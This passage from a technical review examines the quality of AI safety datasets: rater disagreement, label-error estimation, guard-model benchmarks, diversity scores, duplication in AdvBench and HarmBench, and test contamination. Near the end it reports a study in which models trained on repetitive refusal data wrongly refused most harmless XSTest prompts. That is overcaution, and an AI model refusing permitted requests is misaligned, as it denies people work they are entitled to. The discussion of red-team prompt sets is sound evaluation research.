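*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) used this ratio on safety ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images. The 630 raters agreed little overall, with an average reliability of 0.25. Most broad groups had ratios close to 1, and the highest was 1.12, for Black raters. Among Black raters from Generation Z, the ratio was 1.38, so a study that balanced age and ethnicity separately could miss the most distinctive group.

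In this study the experts were more lenient than the crowd, the opposite of what DICES found. Most experts rated about 25% of the images as safe when the diverse raters rated them as unsafe, and the gap was widest for images involving bias. The scoring may explain some of this reversal, because each person in the crowd rated harm to themselves and harm to others, and the study used the higher rating. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that experts will be more cautious than a crowd.

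A rater's demographic group roughly predicts how they will label. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a rater's moral values and labelling habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. Because data on those values and habits is expensive to collect, the paper studies cultural values as a cheaper alternative. It finds that culture mattered even in safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

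Using language models instead of people to label data doesn't remove the items that are hard to label. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models disagreed with human raters mostly on items the raters also disagreed on among themselves. The study found no consistent bias towards any demographic group.

### Labelling by detailed definitions

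Many developers want labels that follow one policy and don't need them to represent everybody's views, so they treat disagreement as a sign that the policy needs more detail. Berlin and Swanda (2026) took this approach at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote a document, which they call a constitution, for each harm category, with required elements, decision rules, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The constitution for harassment is over 300 lines long.

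Labellers give each conversation two labels per category, one for whether someone intended harm and one for whether harmful content appeared. In the wi-fi example from the first section, the request could count as harmful intent, but the conversation would contain no harmful content because the assistant refused.

Berlin and Swanda gave the same constitutions to three people and three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), who all labelled 392 HarmBench conversations. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio failed to agree unanimously about intent:

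| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, that is 118 of the 392 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. The category ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where the human majority and the model majority differed, and found that people often chose a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking non-violent crime. The models judged each category separately, so they couldn't make this mistake. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the human task was organised, and asking people about one category at a time might narrow it.

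The constitutions also helped the models agree with each other. On WildChat, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 conversations per 1,000 with a paragraph-long definition and in 1.5 with the full constitution. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold.

These are raw disagreement rates, so the class-balance effect applies to them too. The constitutions contain many exclusions, such as fiction without a real target, so models that follow them will probably flag fewer conversations. Suppose two models each flag 50 conversations in 1,000, with 26 flagged by both. They disagree on 48, and their kappa is about 0.5. Under a narrower definition, each flags two, with one flagged by both. They now disagree on only two, a 24-fold reduction, but their kappa is still about 0.5. The real reductions may well reflect better agreement, but we can't tell from the disagreement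 rate without knowing how many conversations each model flagged.

Berlin and Swanda also checked a sample of the remaining disagreements by hand. Most were ambiguous because each model cited a real provision of the constitution, and a person could settle the disagreement only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. A longer definition may not solve this missing-context problem.

### Why consistent judges can be wrong

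Agreement between judges is useful evidence that a label is correct only if the judges would make different mistakes. A judge that labels every prompt safe is perfectly consistent, and three copies of it would always agree, but they would mislabel every unsafe prompt. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes (see the section on circularity), so Berlin and Swanda chose models from different companies.

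The definition can also be wrong for the purpose. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category. For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions led to different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. Three judges could therefore agree on every item under one definition and be wrong about a fifth or more of them under another. Berlin and Swanda report that labels based on the full constitution came closer to expert adjudication than those based on shorter definitions. This is good evidence that the models followed Cisco's policy, but a developer with a different policy would need a separate check.

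High agreement can be a warning sign when people are known to differ. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 43,050 samples built from DICES prompts. They reported a reliability of 0.87 and low sensitivity to demographics, which they took as confirmation that such evaluation can be "demographically robust". But the people who rated DICES disagreed a great deal, so the agreement among the models could just as well mean that they share one view and miss the others.

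People can share errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressing working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, so the raters would still agree while their labels got worse. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

In a preference dataset, raters can correctly agree on which response is better even when that response is still bad, as with many of the HH-RLHF responses that Chehbouni and colleagues checked.

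### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

The most direct way to estimate label error is to have experts re-label a random sample without seeing the original labels. If they find errors in a share p of n items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 24 errors in 400 items, p is 6% and the interval runs from about 3.7% to 8.3%.

This formula fails when errors are very rare. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people reviewed 128 items from a dataset for training guard models. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. For the reviewer who found no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the whole dataset is certainly free of errors. A better calculation finds the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors in 128 random items. That rate is 2.3%, or 2,300 wrong labels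 in a dataset of 100,000 items. For the reviewer who found one error, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives 0.1% to 4.3%.

When harmful items are rare, it is better to sample the two labels separately. In a dataset of 1,000 items, for example, 50 might be labelled harmful and 950 safe. If experts find that 20% of the "harmful" labels and 2% of the "safe" labels are wrong, there are 10 errors in the first group and 19 in the second. The overall error rate is only 2.9%, but the dataset contains 40 + 19 = 59 harmful items, and 19 of them, nearly a third, are labelled safe. Because of these wrong labels, a guard that caught every harmful item would appear to raise 19 false alarms.

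All of this assumes that the experts are right. When the mismatch is as large as in DICES, "rate of disagreement with the experts' policy" would be a more accurate name for the result.

### Finding likely errors with confident learning

Experts can't re-label everything, so researchers also use models to pick out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely used method. It needs only the existing labels and a classifier trained on them. Here is how it would work on a dataset with 800 items labelled safe and 200 labelled harmful:

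1. Split the data into four parts. Train a classifier on three parts and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate, so that every item gets a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. Set a threshold for each label by averaging the predicted probability of that label over the items that have it. Say this gives 0.70 for "harmful" and 0.90 for "safe".
3. Look for items that pass the threshold for the other label. An item labelled safe with a 0.75 probability of being harmful is a suspected error. One with a probability of 0.60 passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, although the classifier considers it more likely harmful than safe.
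4. Count the items. Say that 720 of the 800 "safe" items pass a threshold and 36 of them look harmful, while 150 of the 200 "harmful" items pass one and 15 of them look safe.
5. Scale the counts up to the full groups. This gives 36/720 × 800 = 40 errors among the "safe" labels and 15/150 × 200 = 20 among the "harmful" ones, so an estimated 6% of all labels are wrong.
6. Rank the suspected errors by how strongly the classifier disagrees with the label, then remove them or send them to a person.

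The separate thresholds matter because classifiers are often more confident about one label than another. If the classifier rarely gives items a high probability of harm, the threshold for "harmful" is lower.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, including that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the item's true class. That seems unlikely for safety data, where raters are much more likely to mislabel a dark joke than a request for bomb instructions. The researchers tested the method on a set of photographs whose labels they had flipped at random, at fixed rates for each class, so the test met this condition by design. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) later found that the errors the method identified in the same set didn't match the ones people recognised.

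The method can also miss consistent mistakes. If raters label every joke about nationality as harmful, the classifier will learn to do the same, and none of those labels will look suspicious. The method assumes that each item has one true label, so it may list a reasonable minority view as an error. I would use it to decide which items to re-read, and use a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. The section on data valuation describes another way to find suspicious labels, by tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples.

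*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used automated checks on 11 datasets built from collections such as Civil Comments, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and found and fixed label errors in an average of 6.16% of items. For comparison, *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% for the test sets of ten popular machine-learning datasets. The section on transfer discusses how much such errors harm the training of reward models.

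### Re-labelling the test sets of guard models

Label errors in a test set can make a good guard model look bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examined 1,420 apparent failures of its own guard model on its English benchmark. Of the prompts labeled harmful that the guard had classified as safe, it judged 77% to be mislabeled, including paraphrasing exercises and obvious exaggeration. It judged only 3% of the guard's apparent false alarms to be mislabeled.

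The 77% is the rate of label errors among the harmful-labelled prompts that the guard missed, not across the whole benchmark. If a guard misses 300 of 5,000 prompts labelled harmful, and 77% of those 300 labels are wrong, then the audit has found errors in 231 of the 5,000 labels, or 4.6%. Nobody re-examined the prompts that the guard flagged, so there may be more errors among them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same selection effect in image benchmarks, where the items that models fail are more likely to be mislabelled.

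Correcting labels only where a guard failed also biases its score, because the corrections can raise the score but never lower it. Some of the guard's wrong predictions probably match wrong labels, and those still count as successes. HaloGuard's developers may also have used the same definition of harm in the audit as in training, in which case some of the "mislabels" are differences between their policy and the benchmark's. A fairer audit would include a random sample of the guard's successes and hide both the guard's prediction and the benchmark's label from the reviewers.

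Suleymanov and colleagues also found some label noise in existing benchmarks. Their system has language models debate whether a response is safe, citing a written policy, and they suggest using it to help people audit datasets. But auditors who re-read only the items where the system's verdict differs from the label will have the same selection problem.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of records of AI agents using tools, had five of its makers review every item. They changed the overall safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five items, but among those that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. A low error rate for "unsafe" therefore doesn't guarantee that the detailed labels are reliable, and a developer who wants to count failures by category should check them separately.

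### An intermediate label for disputed cases

Some guard models now have a third label, partly because safety datasets follow conflicting policies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is controversial if its safety depends on context or on the operator's policy. The operator can choose to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

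The developers had few examples that people had labelled controversial, so they created the label automatically. They had noticed that a classifier trained on more safe examples becomes more permissive. They split their training data in half, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half, and applied both to the other half. Where the two disagreed, the item became controversial. (The report says that the strict classifier had the extra safe examples, which contradicts the developers' own observation and is probably a slip.)

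The F1 scores of the largest version on five sets of English test prompts show how much the choice of mode matters:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Switching the guard from strict to loose mode raises its score by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. The guard's underlying judgments are the same in both modes, so the change comes entirely from what each dataset counts as harmful. Researchers can change that threshold even within one dataset. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, for example, counts Aegis's "needs caution" prompts as harmful.

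The choice of mode also affects the headline comparison. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode did better on each set. With one fixed mode, the average would be about 86, slightly below that of PolyGuard, a rival guard, which averages 87.0. The fixed-mode figure is more relevant because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing which will do better.

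The "controversial" label marks items on which two classifiers disagreed, but people might disagree about different items. A dataset that published every rater's vote would let operators set their own thresholds. A children's app could block anything that a fifth of raters considered unsafe, while a legal research service could block only what a clear majority considered unsafe. With only three to five raters per item, though, one rater's vote would be enough to block an item in the children's app.

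## Diversity and duplication: how many different cases the dataset holds

A dataset can have a correct label on every item and still hold few different cases. If 500 prompts are 100 requests, each worded five ways, a tester learns less from them than from 500 different requests. Researchers have proposed dozens of diversity scores that could detect this, but different scores often rank the same two datasets in opposite order.

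### Variety, balance and disparity

One reason for the disagreement is that "diversity" can mean three things, which Andy Stirling separated in a 2007 article on diversity in science and technology. Variety is the number of categories in a collection. Balance is how evenly the items fall into them. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Here is how four sets of 100 prompts would compare:

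| Prompts | Variety | Balance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on phishing emails, 50 on fake invoices | Low | High | Low |
| 20 on each of five kinds of fraud | Higher | High | Low |
| 96 on fraud, one each on weapons, self-harm, privacy and hate | Higher | Low | High |
| 20 each on fraud, weapons, self-harm, privacy and hate | Higher | High | High |

The categories don't have to be harms. A researcher could equally count writing styles or jailbreak tactics.

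Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, measured balance in seven collections of attack prompts. They had GPT-4o mini sort the prompts into 100 categories of malicious intent and computed the entropy of the result:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of prompts in each category. A perfectly even spread over 100 categories would score 6.64. TRIDENT-Core, whose prompts came from a language model playing invented characters, scored 6.21, and the other six collections scored between 5.08 and 5.56. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is about 74 for TRIDENT-Core, 46 for HH-RLHF and 34 for ATTAQ, the least balanced. Entropy ignores disparity, though, so it would give the second and fourth sets in the table above the same score.

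### Counting repeated wording

The simplest measures need no categories and look only at words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"How to pick a lock" and "how to pick a safe" contain eight two-word sequences in total, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or about 0.63. If the second prompt were "ways of opening a door without its key", all 11 sequences would be different and the score would be 1, although both prompts ask for much the same thing. The score also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases such as "how do I" are repeated, so scores are comparable only between samples of equal size.

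Self-BLEU compares every item with all the others. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula:

Self-BLEU = average over all items of BLEU(item, all other items)

A high Self-BLEU means low diversity. The number of comparisons needed to compute it grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 10,000 prompts require nearly 100 million.

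A cheaper method is to compress the whole dataset with an ordinary file-compression program, which saves space by storing repeated strings only once:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio means low diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio is fast to compute and captures information similar to that in slower n-gram overlap scores. It recommends reporting the compression ratio, Self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams together, because the three correlate only weakly with each other.

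Because diversity scores correlate weakly, a dataset's maker can also usually find one that makes the dataset look good. TRIDENT-Core had the highest ratio of different words to total words of the seven collections, at 0.18, while the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.15. On Self-BLEU it only tied with HH-RLHF and WildChat at 0.04, even though its makers had already removed prompts with high BLEU overlap. On the lexical diversity index, WildChat scored well above TRIDENT-Core, 46 to 39.

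All of these scores can also make different requests look similar. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their wording, but the first is about stopping a program and the second is about killing a snake.

### From average distance to the Vendi score

Embeddings avoid some of these problems because they represent texts by meaning. The most common embedding-based score is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of items.

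The mean distance between items quickly approaches a ceiling as variety grows. If a large dataset has k groups of equal size, with identical items within each group and a similarity of 0 between groups, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k, the chance that two random items come from different groups. It is 0.90 for 10 groups and 0.99 for 100, so a tenfold increase in variety raises it by only 0.09.

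In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared answers that people and language models wrote to the same general questions. The mean distance was 0.971 for the human answers and 0.951 for the models' answers, a gap the researchers described as modest. In the idealised dataset, however, those values would correspond to about 35 and 20 groups, so a small gap between mean distances near the maximum can reflect a large difference in variety. These group counts are only an illustration, because real texts are all somewhat similar to each other.

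Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score without this problem. It comes from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For n items:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is a table of the similarities between every pair of items. They describe how the collection divides among independent directions. They are shares, since they are never negative and add up to 1. The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when no two items are at all similar.

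Take four prompts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

1. The similarity table K is:

| | A | A (copy) | B | B (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A (copy) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (copy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

2. Dividing every entry by 4 gives a matrix with eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0.
3. The zeros contribute nothing, so the entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
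4. The Vendi score is exp(ln 2) = 2.

The four prompts correctly count as two different cases. Each nonzero eigenvalue here is the share of the dataset made up of one distinct prompt. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves a general theorem relating eigenvalues to how often items recur. With three copies of A and one of B, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the score falls to 1.75 because the dataset is less evenly split.

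The Vendi score also accounts for partial similarity. The two lock questions in the first section had a similarity of 0.96, which gives eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.02 and a score of 1.10, so together they count as slightly more than one prompt.

On real data, the "effective number" depends heavily on the embedding. With cosine similarity, it can't exceed the embedding's number of dimensions, so 10,000 unrelated requests would score at most 384 with a 384-dimensional embedding. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) measured 1,000 lines of news text at 90, and 1,000 lines from a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube at 203. These scores are evidence that the mixture is more diverse, but not that the news lines contain exactly 90 different cases.

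The embedding also determines which kind of diversity the score measures. The same researchers compared roughly 800 essays by people with 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained to capture meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for the people's essays and 83.8 for the models'. With one trained to capture style, the scores were 3.3 for the people's essays and 1.57 for the models'. The prompts in a safety dataset from a single generator could likewise cover many subjects but all sound like one writer.

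### A benchmark for the measures themselves

To find out which measures work, a researcher needs collections whose true order of diversity is already known. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built such collections and used them to test 21 embedding-based measures. Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, consists of sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each. Only one component changes along each sequence:

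- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50.
- For balance, the spread over 50 categories ranges from perfectly even to a case where one category holds half the items and the next four hold another 30%.
- For disparity, the researchers keep 50 categories but draw them from between 10 and 50 broader families, so that the categories become less related.

A measure does well if its scores put the five datasets in the right order. The researchers quantified this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. They repeated each test with five random seeds. They ran the tests on artificial points, which gave them exact control, and on Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as categories.

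Six measures achieved an average correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components with the artificial points, with little variation between seeds, but none did with real sentences. The average correlation for mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, fell by about half, and the Vendi score did better on every component. Disparity was the hardest component to measure in both settings. No measure responded to one component alone, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether a dataset gained new categories or just a more even spread.

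Graph entropy did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on real sentences, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. It divides each item's distances to all the others by their sum so they act as probabilities, computes their entropy, and adds up the entropies for all items. The score is high when every item is about equally far from all the rest.

However, graph entropy is hard to interpret. It grows with the number of items, so scores from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable, and its values fall close together. It was 6,898.4 for the 1,000 news lines and 6,902.2 for the mixture of four sources, out of a maximum of about 6,907. When the tool's developers mixed only scientific abstracts into the news, graph entropy fell slightly to 6,897.5, while the Vendi score rose from 90 to 138.

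Su and colleagues recommend other measures for single components, including the Chamfer distance for variety, which is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. This measure is useful for safety data because it drops when many items have copies. If a developer duplicated every prompt in a dataset, the Chamfer distance would fall to zero, while the Vendi score, which measures how many different cases there are, wouldn't change.

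These rankings may not carry over fully to safety prompts. EmbDivBench contains encyclopaedia sentences, and about 18% of them were not about their supposed topic. The results also depended on the embedding model, with mean pairwise distance measuring balance poorly under one model and well under another. But a measure that fails to order Wikipedia topics is unlikely to do better on harmful requests, which often differ by only a word or two.

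### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter looked directly for duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, counting an item as unique if its similarity to every other item stayed below a threshold. Since there is no agreed threshold, they ran the same test for comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after cutting it down to the size of each safety dataset. They considered this comparison lenient because attacks on a model should be more varied than school mathematics problems.

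| Dataset | Unique at a threshold of 0.85 | Threshold at which 85% are unique |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 11% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K, same size as AdvBench | nearly 94% | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 84% | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, same size as HarmBench | 96.5% | 0.80 |

At a stricter threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to another item, which is the figure given in the first section. Even at 0.99, over 11% are almost exact copies. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, but at 0.85 it still has over four times as many as the mathematics problems.

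Stock phrases explain much of this. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent one-, two- and three-word sequences in the two datasets combined, and found that expressions such as "step-by-step instructions", "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" recur across many prompts. A phrase often appears in several variants, such as stealing sensitive, confidential and personal information in three separate prompts. The topics may be varied enough, but many prompts ask for nearly the same thing in nearly the same words.

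The phrases also make the prompts unrealistic, since someone planning a crime has good reason not to state their intent. Golchin and Wetter found that safety scores change sharply when these phrases are removed, so models seem to react to the phrases themselves.

Some of the prompts counted as duplicates may share only their wording. Two prompts that both ask for a tutorial "without getting caught" could score as similar even if they concern different crimes. Mathematics problems are also longer, which gives them more room to differ. Neither point easily explains the gap between 11% and 94%, and the audit's examples include groups of prompts that clearly share the same intent.

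The number of different cases in a dataset depends on both the share of unique items and how the duplicates group together. If 11% of AdvBench is unique, 57 of its 520 items have no duplicate and the other 463 have at least one. The dataset then holds nearly 290 different cases if those 463 come in pairs, but only about 100 if they come in groups of ten.

### What duplicates cost a tester

The usual 95% margin of error on a failure rate p assumes that each of n prompts provides independent evidence:

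margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that fails on 5% of 520 prompts, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. If those prompts carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the margin is 4.3 points. A tester who uses the smaller margin to compare this model with one that fails 8% of the time might report a difference that the data can't support.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the effective sample size when items come in groups of m:

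effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a group. It is 1 if a model always treats all rewordings of a request the same way, and 0 if its response to one doesn't help predict its response to another. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.47, 520 prompts provide as much information as about 100 independent prompts. Since ρ depends on the model, the same dataset can be more informative about an erratic model than about a consistent one.

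*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, applies a simple version of this correction to 200 queries about biological and chemical harm. It flags 38 as redundant, all from one source of questions on laboratory protocols, leaving 162 effectively unique queries. On that basis, an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor is probably too small if the duplicates stay in the average. The redundant queries form groups of up to 12, and a group of 12 has twelve times the influence of a single query. If a model responded the same way to every query in a group, the 200 queries would provide only as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The count of 162 would be correct if the tester kept only one query from each group. Removing the duplicates would also keep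 laboratory protocols from counting more than other subjects in the average.

Duplicates also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how strongly such a result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, it takes 138 independent prompts without a failure to favour the lower rate by 2 to 1. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and if they are all independent, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If duplication makes them equivalent to only 100 independent prompts, the odds fall to 1.7 to 1.

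Adding more prompts of the same kind is inefficient. *SafetyFlow* (2025), which describes a system that builds safety benchmarks automatically, found that small test sets gave unstable scores while large ones became redundant, and settled on about 22,500 prompts.

### Whether diverse data make better models

Testers have a clear statistical reason to want diversity, but the evidence is mixed on whether more diverse training data produces a better model.

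TRIDENT ran the most direct experiment. It made two less diverse versions of its dataset, one by having a language model rewrite the prompts in simpler vocabulary and one by keeping only prompts with high Self-BLEU. It then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each version and measured the share of attacks that drew a response with the maximum harm rating. Averaged over the five test sets not built from the training collections, the share was 28% before training, 20% after training on either of the less diverse versions, and 13% after training on the original. The rewriting may have changed more than vocabulary, but two different ways of reducing diversity had the same effect.

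Between datasets, the relationship disappears. The researchers also trained the same model on 3,000 examples from each of six existing collections. The table shows the average success rate of attacks on the same five test sets, two of which now included jailbreaks:

| Training data | Entropy of intents | Self-BLEU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTAQ | 5.08 | 0.08 | 12% |
| AART | 5.19 | 0.13 | 10% |
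| Safe-RLHF | 5.25 | 0.06 | 15% |
| WildBreak | 5.49 | 0.05 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | 5.51 | 0.04 | 28% |
| WildChat | 5.56 | 0.04 | 16% |

The two most diverse collections, in the lower rows of the table, had the worst safety results. HH-RLHF's responses probably explain its result, since the earlier audit found that 44% of its preferred responses were harmful. Wu and colleagues kept the original responses in HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, but the other four collections contained only prompts, so they had GPT-4o mini write careful responses for them. Among those four, WildChat had the most even spread of intents and the highest rate of successful attacks. Diversity can't make up for bad responses, though six datasets are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

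*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, May 2026) examines training data for detectors of four kinds of bad output: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy, and unfaithfulness to a source document. Well-behaved models seldom produce these outputs, so the researchers generated examples by activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. They replaced the bad examples in a detector's training data with steered ones and compared the resulting detector with one trained on examples from adversarial prompting.

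The best steered data beat prompted data for three of the four concepts, but only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompted data at all. Of those, 31 were for unfaithfulness and none were for toxicity. Stronger steering made the outputs match the intended behaviour better but also made them less coherent and usually more alike. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the configurations that best produced the behaviour tended to give worse detectors.

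The researchers therefore scored each configuration by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, after scaling each from 0 to 1:

score = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

Like F1, this score falls sharply if any one value is low. Data with 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity would score 0.25, while data with 0.6 on all three would score 0.6.

Adding diversity to the score made it a more reliable predictor of the detector's performance. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of success and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with the detector's AUROC, and including diversity raised this to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the diversity measure. Coherence by itself predicted AUROC better than any of these combinations, with a correlation of 0.60. Across all four concepts, the correlation for the score with diversity was always positive but never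 above 0.49, so the score accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in AUROC. The correlation reached 0.62 to 0.65 in a smaller experiment on unfaithfulness that steered only one layer of the model. A developer could reasonably use the combined score to discard poor configurations before training, but would still have to train a few detectors to find the best one.

Diversity of sources can make a model less safe. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary questions answered by either one language model or several, then tried to jailbreak them and looked for responses that were both harmful and well written. When small models had supplied the answers, a single source was riskier. The single-source version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced 36% of all such responses, compared with the 25% it would have produced if the four versions had equal shares. With the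 70-billion-parameter Llama, the pattern changed as the source models got larger, and answers from several large models led to more dangerous responses.

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models have different safety habits, so mixing their answers gives conflicting signals. They also note that their mixtures differed in style and safety training as well as in the number of sources, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of diversity. The training data also included no safety data. The result is still a reason to check a mixed dataset for consistent refusals before assuming that more generators are better.

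### Varied prompts with uniform refusals

A dataset can have thousands of different prompts but nearly the same response to all of them. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring diversity only in the parts of a record where it affects the trained model. That means measuring only the prompts for a guard model that classifies prompts, but both the prompts and the responses for a chatbot, which learns to imitate the responses.

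Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, computed distinct-2 for about 100,000 examples from each of three safety collections and from a general one:

| Collection | Responses only | Prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.152 | 0.177 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 0.103 | 0.218 |
| Tülu 3, general part | 0.205 | 0.338 |

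The responses in WildJailbreak are less than a quarter as varied as the general collection, largely because so many use the same apologetic phrases. The Tülu safety data's diversity score more than doubles when the prompts are included, so a developer who measured prompts and responses together could overlook how repetitive the refusals are.

Liu and colleagues argue that such repetition teaches models to refuse by reflex. They trained a small Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on the harmless prompts in XSTest. The model wrongly refused 63% of them with no safety data in the mixture, 84% when safety data made up 40%, and 97% when it was all safety data. However, the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the wording of the refusals, and a model that sees more refusals of any kind may refuse more. Separating the two explanations would require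 keeping the number of refusals fixed and varying only their wording.

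## Contamination: whether the test items were already seen

A varied, correctly labelled test set can still give a misleading score if the model has trained on it. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model may not need to remember much to benefit. Every prompt in AdvBench and HarmBench is harmful, so a guard model can label a prompt correctly just by recognising that it comes from one of those lists.

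### How test items get into training data

Suppose a test includes the prompt "How can I guess my neighbour's wi-fi password?" There are several ways a model could have met it:

| Kind of contamination | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same prompt, word for word |
| Paraphrase | "What's the trick to working out the wi-fi code next door?", or a translation |
| Shared source prompt | A different prompt that someone adapted from the same older question |
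| Exposure in pretraining | A web page that reproduces the published test |

Exposure to test items during pretraining is the hardest kind of contamination to rule out, because most guard developers start from another company's language model and can't inspect the text it was trained on.

Deleting exact copies of the test items is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic data based on the original questions can remain.

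Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the remedies that fail against it. Keeping a test private prevents copies and paraphrases of its items from reaching the training data. It doesn't help if the private items are based on public material, or if they follow a pattern common in training, as a new prompt full of AdvBench's stock phrases would. It also doesn't help if an AI agent finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

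### Searching the training data

A tester with access to the training data can search it for the test items. Exact matching is the simplest method, but it misses items that have been reworded.

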